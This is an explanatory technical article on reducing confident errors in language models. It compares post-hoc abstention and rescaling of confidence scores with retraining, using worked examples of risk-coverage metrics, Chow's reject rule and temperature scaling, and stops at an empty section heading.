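# Reducing confident errors: abstention at inference time compared with retraining

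## What is a confident error, and what can be changed to prevent it?

A confident error is a wrong answer with a high confidence score. The score can be any number that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, regularly make such errors, and developers can reduce them in two broad ways. One is post-hoc abstention, in which they leave the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts) unchanged and withhold finished answers whose score is too low. The other is to change the weights so that the model answers better, declines more often or reports its confidence more accurately.

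An example from chemistry shows why the first way can fail. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, what gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. When they asked plainly, the model correctly answered hydrogen chloride over repeated tries. When they put a few chatty lines from someone struggling with a school project before the same question, the model answered hydrogen gas and assigned a probability of 0.98 to the start of that answer. A filter that withholds answers below 0.90, or even 0.97, would let this error through. Sampling repeatedly would not have helped much either, because the samples showed practically no disagreement in meaning.

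Researchers set their own thresholds for "high" confidence, so an error that counts as confident in one paper may not in another. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an audit of Apple's on-device model, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) counted any stated confidence of 80 out of 100 or more as high. Simhi and colleagues used the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, which was about 0.5 for one model.

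How much a filter catches also depends heavily on the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, put 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents to six leading models, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers, and 82.9% of them were right. A filter at 90 would have withheld nothing and passed all 21 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 made 13 errors on the same questions. There the same filter would have caught eight, at the price of 18 right answers. (The exact counts are shaky, since the automatic grader failed some right answers for their wording.)

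### Ten scored answers

To illustrate the measures used in this field, suppose a model answers ten questions, seven correctly, and each answer has a score. The table sorts the answers from highest to lowest score. In each row, the last two columns show the result of a threshold that accepts the answer in that row and all those above it.

| Answer | Score | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
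| 1 | 0.97 | no | 10% | 1/1 = 100% |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 20% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 3 | 0.93 | yes | 30% | 1/3 = 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.91 | yes | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.84 | yes | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | yes | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.70 | no | 70% | 2/7 = 28.6% |
| 8 | 0.60 | yes | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.50 | yes | 90% | 2/9 = 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.30 | no | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the threshold at 0.90, the model answers four questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 40% and selective risk is 25%. The risk is 16.7% at a threshold of 0.80 and 50% at 0.95. A stricter threshold increases the risk here because the highest-scoring answer is wrong. The lowest risk that any threshold on this score can achieve, called its error floor, is 16.7%. Reducing the risk further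 requires a different score or different answers.

Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, sums the curve up in one number, and lower is better. For N answers it is just the average of the last column:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the selective risk among the $k$ highest-scoring answers. The table's AURC is 0.351. Two reference points help in reading that. Withholding answers in random order leaves the expected risk at the overall error rate whatever the coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, so a random score would get 0.30. The best possible order puts every right answer above every wrong one. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives a formula for that case, and here it comes to 0.065.

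So the score in the table is worse than shuffling because of a single answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form of AURC that gives an error more weight the higher it ranks. On the ten answers, the error at 0.97 contributes 0.293 of the total of 0.351. If its score were 0.20 instead, AURC would fall to 0.096.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 12 of them, for an AUROC of 0.57. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Values can also fall below 0.5. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports 0.28 to 0.36 across four families of open models, whose stated confidence was higher on fabrications than on correct answers.

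The example score is slightly better than guessing by AUROC but worse by AURC. Both results are correct, because AUROC counts every pair equally while AURC gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking, where the confident errors are. A drawback of AURC is that it also improves when the model gets more questions right, even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

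### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

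With five bins of equal width, the table's top bin (0.8 to 1) holds six of the ten answers. Their average score is 0.90 and 83.3% of them are right, so the gap is 0.067. Multiplied by the bin's share of the answers, 0.6, that gap adds 0.04 to ECE. The other bins add 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03, for a total of 0.15. ECE depends a good deal on the choice of bins. A single bin gives 0.05, and a separate bin for each answer gives 0.34. Comparing ECE values across papers is therefore risky, because published studies use different bins. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses 15 bins of equal width, while *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

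If all ten scores are replaced with 0.70, calibration is perfect and ECE is zero, because seven of the ten answers are right. But the score is useless as a filter, since any threshold accepts either every answer or none. AUROC is 0.5, and AURC is 0.30 (averaged over random orderings of the tied scores, as in *ShiftGuard*).

In the opposite case, the model gives 0.51 for each right answer and 0.50 for each wrong one. These are very poor probabilities, since the model is always right at 0.51 and always wrong at 0.50. ECE is 0.19 with the same five bins, and 0.49 if each of the two values has its own bin. Yet a threshold of 0.51 accepts all seven right answers and none of the wrong ones, so AUROC is 1 and AURC is 0.065, the best possible for this set of answers.

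Real models show a milder version of this. Luo and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B for calibration and another for ranking, then tested both on the kind of questions used in training. The calibration version had an ECE of 0.05 and an AURC of 0.51. The ranking version had a much worse ECE, 0.24, but a better AURC, 0.44. Calibration is needed when someone reads the confidence figure and acts on it, while filtering answers by confidence requires good ranking.

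### What can be changed

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that, at a fixed coverage, selective risk falls only if the model produces fewer wrong answers or the system gets better at withholding wrong answers and keeping right ones. This distinction is useful for checking each possible intervention, starting with those that change the least.

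Moving the threshold only picks another point on the same curve, trading errors against refusals. That may be all a developer needs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory of where to set the threshold, given how harmful an error is compared with a refusal, to C. K. Chow in 1970. The developer must also decide whether to leave the withheld questions unanswered or have the system pass them to a person or another model, which is called deferral.

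The scores can also be rescaled. Monotone recalibration does this without changing their order. The best-known related method is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that keeping the order the same also keeps the set of accepted answers the same at any given coverage. In the table, rescaling could turn 0.97 into 0.75, but the wrong answer would still rank first.

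A new confidence score can change how answers are ranked without retraining the model that produced them. The score can come from sampling several answers and measuring how well they agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A probe, which is a small classifier, can instead read the model's internal activations and predict whether the answer is right. A second language model can also grade the answers. None of these methods is best everywhere. On trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956, against 0.765 for agreement with three extra samples. Pandey and colleagues found roughly the reverse for Apple's on-device model, also on trivia, with 0.529 for stated confidence and 0.749 for agreement among five samples. The DeepSeek comparison is based on only nine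 wrong answers, so its exact figures are unreliable.

Methods described as needing "no retraining" leave the answering model's weights unchanged, but some still involve training. Sampling needs none, only more computing time per question. A probe must be fitted to a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and a second model may need full training of its own. Even a threshold usually comes from labeled data. Luo and colleagues, for example, chose theirs on 1,272 medical exam questions before testing it on 1,273 others.

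Changing the prompt or the decoding (the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text) also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can change the answers. The school-project lines made them worse, while a prompt change in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) made them better. A system named Jev answered questions that depended on a locally defined term, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of 0.643 on synthetic questions. With the definition in the prompt, the same signal flagged errors well. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement did not come from better confidence alone. Prompts can affect the confidence score even when the answer is fixed. When Meyer and colleagues reworded only the request for a confidence figure, the scores of 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Decoding changes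 can also have no effect. Apple's model stated an average confidence of about 99 whether it had to fill in a fixed format or could write freely.

### Changing the weights

The largest intervention is to train the answering model further, usually through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions with the responses they want and adjust its weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the rewarded answers more probable. When a program can check the answer, as with a math problem that has a known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

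Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among its successes. An older method, PPO, trains a separate network to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO drops that network and compares the model with itself. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an advantage:

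$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the model samples four answers to a question and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, and the wrong ones get −0.58 each and become less likely. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

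What the model learns depends on the reward. Accuracy training rewards right answers but not abstaining. It can make the model right more often, but a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model stated 30% confidence or 97%. Luo and colleagues looked at questions that three differently trained versions of a model all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly. The version rewarded only for correctness stated an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong.

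Confidence training includes the model's stated confidence in the reward. One method, RLCR, subtracts the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore grows with the stated confidence. A wrong answer receives −0.94 at a confidence of 0.97, but only −0.09 at 0.30.

Abstention training teaches the model itself to say "I don't know". R-Tuning uses supervised fine-tuning, with abstention as the desired response to questions beyond the model's knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The resulting model has no external threshold to adjust, so it typically gives a single point rather than a whole risk-coverage curve.

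That makes comparison with a filter difficult. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing which answers to withhold, since the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. A fair test requires matched coverage, meaning that both methods answer the same share of questions.

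## What is the best a reject rule can do for a fixed model?

A reject rule decides whether to give or withhold each of a model's answers. It can't correct wrong answers, so its results depend on how many answers are right and how well it separates them from the wrong ones. The basic theory dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow derived the best rule for machines that read printed characters. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's paper.

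### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

So the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L). If an error loses as many points as a right answer earns (L = 1), the threshold is 0.5. For L = 4 it is 0.8, and for L = 99 it is 0.99. At L = 4, an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns half a point on average, and one with a 70% chance loses half a point. The rule selects the option with the higher expected score on every question, so no other rule that uses the same probabilities can earn a higher average.

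Papers usually assign a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty ε to a rejection, so the system rejects when the chance of being wrong exceeds ε. This is the same rule with ε = 1/(1+L), so L = 4 corresponds to ε = 0.2.

In a second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate follows directly from how often the system rejects at each threshold. This is because, if the probabilities are correct, the expected share of errors among the accepted answers is the average of 1 − p. In principle, a developer could therefore calculate the error rate without marking any answers. For example, if a system accepts three answers with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the expected error rate for such answers is 10%.

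The rule's main weakness is that p is only an estimate in practice. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.85 to every answer in history and chemistry, but 95% of its history answers are right and only 75% of its chemistry answers are. With equal numbers of each, the score is perfectly calibrated overall. At L = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so the rule accepts every answer. The history answers then earn an average of 0.75 points each, while the chemistry answers lose 0.25. A separate threshold for each subject would avoid that loss. The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful, although a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. The threshold should vary with the harm an error would do.

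*Know When to Abstain* derives the optimal rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests. In that form, the rule looks at how common a signal (a particular confidence score, say) is among the model's right answers and divides that by how common it is among the wrong ones. Bayes' theorem connects this ratio to Chow's p:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\text{frequency of the signal among right answers}}{\text{frequency of the signal among wrong answers}}$$

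Here a is the model's full accuracy, its accuracy when it answers everything. At L = 4 the left side has to exceed 4. For a model with 80% accuracy, a/(1−a) is already 4, so any signal that is more common among right answers than wrong ones is enough. A less accurate model needs a better confidence score. At 50% accuracy, a/(1−a) is only 1, so the signal has to be more than four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones.

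### Targets instead of penalties

Few developers can put a number on L. It is easier to set a target, such as "at most 5% of the given answers may be wrong" or "answer at least 80% of questions". Chow mentioned one such alternative in his 1957 paper, minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule solves three problems: minimizing the total cost of errors and rejections, maximizing coverage under a cap on selective risk, and minimizing selective risk under a floor on coverage. An optimal rule accepts answers whose chance of being wrong is below some threshold and rejects those above it. It may have to accept a random fraction of the answers exactly at the threshold to meet the required risk or coverage. The result holds for any fixed classifier, however poor. *Binary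 Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) found the same equivalence between a fixed cost per abstention and a cap on the abstention rate for problems with two classes.

The thresholds themselves can differ a lot, because a target for average risk can let through answers that a developer might withhold if judging each one separately. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 2% chance of being wrong, 30% have a 10% chance and the remaining 20% have a 40% chance. The developer wants as many answers as possible with a selective risk of at most 10%. Accepting the first two groups gives a risk of only 5%, so the optimal rule also accepts two-thirds of the worst group. This raises coverage to 93.3% and the risk to exactly 10%, but some users now get answers with a 40% chance of being wrong. A cost-based rule with L = 4 would have withheld that whole group. The 10% target is equivalent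 to setting L at only 1.5.

One advantage of targets is that the score doesn't have to be a probability. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it ranks inputs in the same order as their true risk does, and such a score is enough to build the optimal rule. The developer can find the threshold by counting errors on labeled examples.

All of this assumes that the true probabilities, or at least their order, are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) studied what a system can learn from examples. In the noise-free case, every input has one definite label, and some classifier in the set under consideration gets all of them right. According to Rabanser and Papernot's summary, the learned system can then approach the ideal trade-off between accuracy and coverage as the data grow. The perfect classifier is always among those that fit the training data, so wherever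 all of those agree, they must be right. The system can answer there and abstain elsewhere, and more data leaves fewer classifiers to disagree.

The 2011 paper drops both assumptions, which is known as the agnostic setting. The system is then compared with the best classifier in the set, which may itself make many errors, so agreement no longer proves that an answer is right. Language models fall under the agnostic setting because we can't assume that some choice of weights would answer every question correctly, and many questions have no single definite answer.

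### A limit from accuracy alone

The number of right answers a fixed model produces limits the accuracy any reject rule can reach, and this limit can be calculated without probabilities. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the developer wants to give 900 of the answers. The best possible rule withholds 100 of the 200 wrong answers, leaving 800 right answers out of 900, or 88.9%. No score can do better because there are no more right answers to include.

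In general, a model with full accuracy a has an accuracy at coverage c of at most

$$\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right)$$

If coverage c is no larger than full accuracy a, a perfect ordering would give only right answers. At higher coverage, it has to include wrong ones. The model therefore can't reach coverage c with accuracy s on the questions it answers if c × s exceeds a. The table shows the lowest full accuracy that could meet various targets.

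| Coverage wanted | 90% of given answers right | 95% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| 80% | 72% | 76% | 79.2% |
| 90% | 81% | 85.5% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

For example, a model can answer 90% of questions at 95% accuracy only if it would get at least 85.5% right when answering all of them. Below that, no reject rule can reach the target, and the answers themselves must improve. Retraining can improve them, but so can using a larger model or adding missing information to the prompt.

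Rabanser and Papernot tested two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The version with 4 billion weights got 59.6% right and the one with 12 billion got 74.5%. A developer who wants to answer 70% of such questions at 95% accuracy needs a model that gets at least 66.5% of all the questions right (70% × 95%). The smaller model can't reach that target, whatever its confidence scores. The larger model meets the minimum, which makes the target possible but doesn't guarantee it.

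The check needs only one accuracy figure, measured on questions like those the system will face. Close to the boundary, that figure has to be precise. On 500 test questions, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which a developer who needs a guarantee has to allow for.

### The selective classification gap

Real scores fall short of the a/c limit. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall in accuracy at a given coverage the selective classification gap. In the ten-answer example from the first section, where seven answers were right, a perfect ordering would have reached 100% accuracy at 60% coverage. The actual scores reached 83.3%, so the gap was 16.7 percentage points. Averaging the gap over all coverage levels gives the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus its best possible value for the same answers. In the example, this is 0.351 − 0.065 = 0.286.

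The gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{gap}(c) = \left[\min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - q^*(c)\right] + \left[q^*(c) - q(c)\right]$$

Here q(c) is the accuracy of the answers the rule accepts at coverage c, and q\*(c) is what that accuracy would be if the rule ranked answers by their true chance of being right. The first bracket is the loss that remains even with that ranking, and the second is the loss from ranking the answers wrongly.

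Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each question in one half of a set and a 65% chance on each question in the other half. Its full accuracy is 80%, so the a/c limit at 50% coverage is 100%. A rule that ranks questions by their true chances would accept the better half and reach 95% accuracy. A rule with a useless score would accept a random half and reach only 80%. Of the 20-point gap between that result and the limit, a better score could recover 15 points, but no reordering by these chances could recover the other 5.

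The "true chance" that an answer is right depends on the information available to the rule. If a question has one correct answer and the model always answers it the same way, then the chance given the full question is either 0 or 1. The first bracket is then zero, and in principle the whole gap comes from bad ordering. But ordering those answers perfectly would require identifying which ones are right, which is nearly the same as having the correct answers. If the rule uses only a confidence score, the relevant chance is the share of right answers among those with the same score.

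Rabanser and Papernot then divide the gap into five sources. Bayes noise is uncertainty in the data. If two labels are possible for the same input, even the best classifier will sometimes be wrong. Approximation error comes from a model that is worse than the best classifier. Ranking error is the second bracket above. Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite test set, and quadrupling the number of test questions roughly halves it. The fifth source combines imperfect training with distribution shift, a difference between the questions in use and those in training. They present the sum of the five as an upper bound on the gap.

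As printed, the bound doesn't hold. The paper defines the approximation error for two labels, 0 and 1, as the average of

$$|\eta_h(x) - \eta(x)|$$

over the accepted inputs, where η(x) is the chance that the label is 1 and η_h(x) is the chance that the model is right. Consider a classifier that always answers 1 when the chance of label 1 is 0.1 for every input. It is right 10% of the time, so both quantities are 0.1 and its approximation error is zero, even though always answering 0 would be right 90% of the time. Bayes noise is 0.1, and ranking error is zero because all inputs are equally risky. The sum allows a gap of at most 0.1 (leaving out sampling noise, training flaws and shift). But at 10% coverage the a/c limit is 100% and the classifier's accuracy is 10%, so the gap is 0.9.

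The extended proof in the appendix uses the same definition. It starts from the exact two-part split, then replaces the first bracket with the average difference between the model's chance of being right and whether it was right. That average is zero by definition, while the bracket in this example is 0.9. The natural fix is to measure how much less often the model is right than the best classifier, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sum is then 0.9 and the bound holds, but it is nearly trivial, because Bayes noise and the corrected term always add up to the selective risk, which the gap can't exceed anyway. The five sources are still useful as a checklist of causes, but they don't add up to the gap.

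The experiments don't depend on the faulty definition, since they measure the gap itself. The researchers used the model's highest class probability as the score on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same work, reports an average gap of 0.086 for a small network and of 0.033 and 0.031 for two larger ones. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained copies reduced these gaps to 0.065, 0.026 and 0.026, while rescaling the scores of a single copy left the gaps almost unchanged. Averaging can also change the answers, so better ordering may not explain the whole improvement. The gap was wider on images where human labelers disagreed more. It also grew when the researchers corrupted the images or tested a cancer detector on scans from a different hospital.

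For the Gemma models, the score was the probability of the first token of the answer. Going from 4 to 12 billion weights reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, and from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. That looks like better selection, but a more accurate model has a smaller gap even with a useless score. Integrating the a/c limit shows that withholding answers at random gives an average gap of

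$$-a \ln a$$

which on MMLU is 0.308 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger one. The actual gaps are 35% and 37% of those values. On ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 68.9%, both models are at about 35%. So the larger model gave more right answers, but relative to random withholding its score was no better at picking them out.

The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. The 4-billion-parameter model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. By the same formula, random withholding gives a gap of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest quarter the score removed at most about 14% of the gap that random withholding would leave. The paper attributes the difference between the quarters to Bayes noise. Difficulty could also explain much of it, because the model probably gets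 questions wrong more often when people and models disagree on them.

A developer can't observe the true chances and so can't calculate the two parts of the gap directly. As a practical test, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a small network on the model's internal features to predict the model's errors, then checking whether it does so better than the model's own confidence. If it does, the ordering can be improved without changing the model. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the extra network added little to the confidence score. It added considerably more on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photos. A negative result is weaker evidence, since a different network or different features might still improve the ordering.

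### An error floor in numbers

A target can pass the a/c test and still be out of reach for the score at hand. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and its scores take only three values:

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Selective risk if this is the lowest score accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 30 | 30/200 = 15% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 75 | 105/500 = 21% |
| 0.70 | 500 | 200 | 305/1,000 = 30.5% |

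The 200 top-scoring answers are tied, and 30 of them are wrong. No threshold can accept some of them and reject the others, and lowering the threshold only adds answers that are worse on average, so the error rate among accepted answers can't fall below 15%. Withholding half of the tied answers at random doesn't help, since on average 15 of the remaining 100 will be wrong. Nor does rescaling the scores, which leaves the same 200 answers tied.

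Full accuracy here is 69.5%, so the a/c test allows a target of 95% accuracy at 50% coverage, which requires a full accuracy of only 47.5%. The actual accuracy at that coverage is 79%. Under Chow's rule, once the error penalty L exceeds about 5.7, the best policy with this score is to withhold every answer, because even the best group has only an 85% chance of being right.

A measured floor is an estimate. If 30 of 200 answers with the top score are wrong, the true error rate at that score could plausibly be from about 10% to 20%. More test questions would narrow that range but wouldn't lower the true error rate.

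To lower the risk further, the system needs a signal that separates the tied answers. Suppose a second check, such as agreement among several samples, flags 20 of the 30 wrong answers at the top and also 20 of the 170 right ones. Withholding the flagged answers leaves 160 answers with 10 errors, a risk of 6.25%, without changing the model's weights. If no available check can distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the 170 right ones, the risk stays at 15% until the model gives different answers.

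## Does rescaling confidence reduce confident errors?

Rescaling changes the confidence scores for a model's answers, but not the answers or the model's weights. It can make the scores match how often the answers are right. It usually doesn't change which answers a filter withholds, but there are exceptions, and for some image classifiers the difference is large.

All the common methods need a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling works on a classifier's logits, the raw scores it gives to each option. It divides them all by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

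$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A T above 1 lowers the top probability, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers usually pick the T that makes the correct options in the labeled set most probable overall. (The same division controls how random a chatbot's text is, but here it only affects the reported confidence.)

Platt scaling works on any single score s, including a confidence figure that a language model states in words. It replaces s with

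$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

and fits a and b to the labeled answers. Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It fits the best staircase that never goes down as the score goes up. Histogram binning sorts the answers into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin.

### Same order, same answers

Suppose the rescaling function φ is strictly increasing, so that a higher old score always gives a higher new one. Then for any answer x and threshold t,

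$$s(x) \ge t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \varphi(s(x)) \ge \varphi(t)$$

The threshold t on the old score and the threshold φ(t) on the new one therefore accept the same answers, so the risk-coverage curve, AURC, AUROC and the error floor do not change.

Temperature scaling with two options is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if a is positive. If a is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order, which helps if the score was worse than guessing. For example, it changes an AUROC of 0.30 to 0.70.

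The 1,000 answers from the end of the previous section show how much calibration can improve without changing the filter. Each answer's new score is the share of right answers among those with the same old score.

| Old score | New score | Answers | Wrong | Selective risk if this is the lowest score accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 300 | 75 | 21% |
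| 0.70 | 0.60 | 500 | 200 | 30.5% |

With one bin per score, ECE falls from 0.123 to zero. But if a developer wants the model to answer half the questions, it gives the same 500 answers as before, and 105 of them are still wrong.

Before rescaling, 200 answers scored at least 0.95, and 30 of them were wrong. After rescaling, no answer did. A study that counts errors scored 0.95 or higher as confident would report a drop from 30 to zero, even though the model gives the same wrong answers. Rescaling still helps users who skip checking whenever the system reports 95% confidence, but 170 right answers also lose their high score.

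Rescaling also helps when the threshold is fixed in advance. If a right answer gains 1 point and an error loses 4, Chow's rule puts the threshold at 0.8. With the old scores, this threshold accepts 500 answers, for a total of 395 − 4 × 105 = −25 points. With the new scores, it accepts only the 200 highest-scoring answers, for a total of 170 − 4 × 30 = +50 points. The improvement comes entirely from answering fewer questions, and raising the old threshold to 0.95 would have had the same effect.

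### A test on content moderation

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on language models that moderate content. The benchmark combines seven public safety datasets into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, and a model must decide whether to flag each one. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option out of the two, so temperature scaling can't change how the items rank by confidence. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, averaging over 20 random splits.

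| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Error rate, all decisions | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

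All six models were badly overconfident. At Llama's temperature of 9.0, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the error rates in the last two columns.

The table also shows that ECE is a poor guide to which model to use with a filter. Before scaling, OLMo was as well calibrated as the best model, yet a quarter of its most confident decisions were wrong. ECE is also a poor guide to which confidence score to use. For all six models, confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at ranking wrong decisions below correct ones.

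Rabanser and Papernot found much the same with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on exam questions, where temperature scaling lowered ECE but didn't narrow the selective classification gap. Averaging five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both, but that requires training. On the 100-category and car-photo image tests, the error-predicting network from the previous section did much better than even temperature-scaled confidence, so rescaling had left useful information in the classifier's internal features unused. Temperature scaling also didn't help in a test on medical exam questions, which a later section describes.

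### Temperature with many options

With three or more options, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs. In the first, the top option leads both rivals by 1 logit. In the second, it leads one rival by 0.1 and the other by 3. At T = 1 the first input has the higher confidence (0.576 against 0.512), but at T = 3 the second does (0.428 against 0.411).

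The paper argues that such swaps are rare because the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, because the order stays reversed after the crossing. In the example, the curves cross at about T = 1.7, so any fitted temperature above that reverses the order.

Swaps can matter a lot with 1,000 options, as in ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos. Suppose the top option for a photo of a dog leads all 999 others by 6 logits. For a photo of a cat, the top option leads one close rival by 1 logit and the other 998 by 12. Before rescaling, confidence is 0.73 for the cat but only 0.29 for the dog, despite the dog's larger lead over its nearest rivals, because 999 small probabilities add up. At T = 0.5, those probabilities nearly vanish, and confidence rises to 0.99 for the dog and 0.88 for the cat.

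This probably explains much of an apparent conflict in the literature. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC and the results of filtering. The models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, as in the dog and cat example, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse.

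*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. But most of the methods tested change the model's weights during training. Label smoothing, for example, trains a model toward slightly less than full certainty, and mixup trains it on blends of two images. On small photos in ten categories, label smoothing lowered one network's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819, and mixup lowered it to 0.869, even though mixup improved ECE. AUROC fell because right answers lost confidence, so their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. These results are a reason for caution about certain kinds of training, but they provide little evidence about rescaling a finished model's scores.

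Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling. It made error detection slightly worse, and even choosing the best temperature on the test set gave a negligible gain. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) also reports harm from many calibration methods, including some that developers apply after training. Zhu and colleagues were mainly concerned with overconfident networks, which need a temperature above 1, and Galil and colleagues also saw losses in such networks. So the two studies disagree less about temperature scaling than their conclusions suggest.

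### Repairing a broken score

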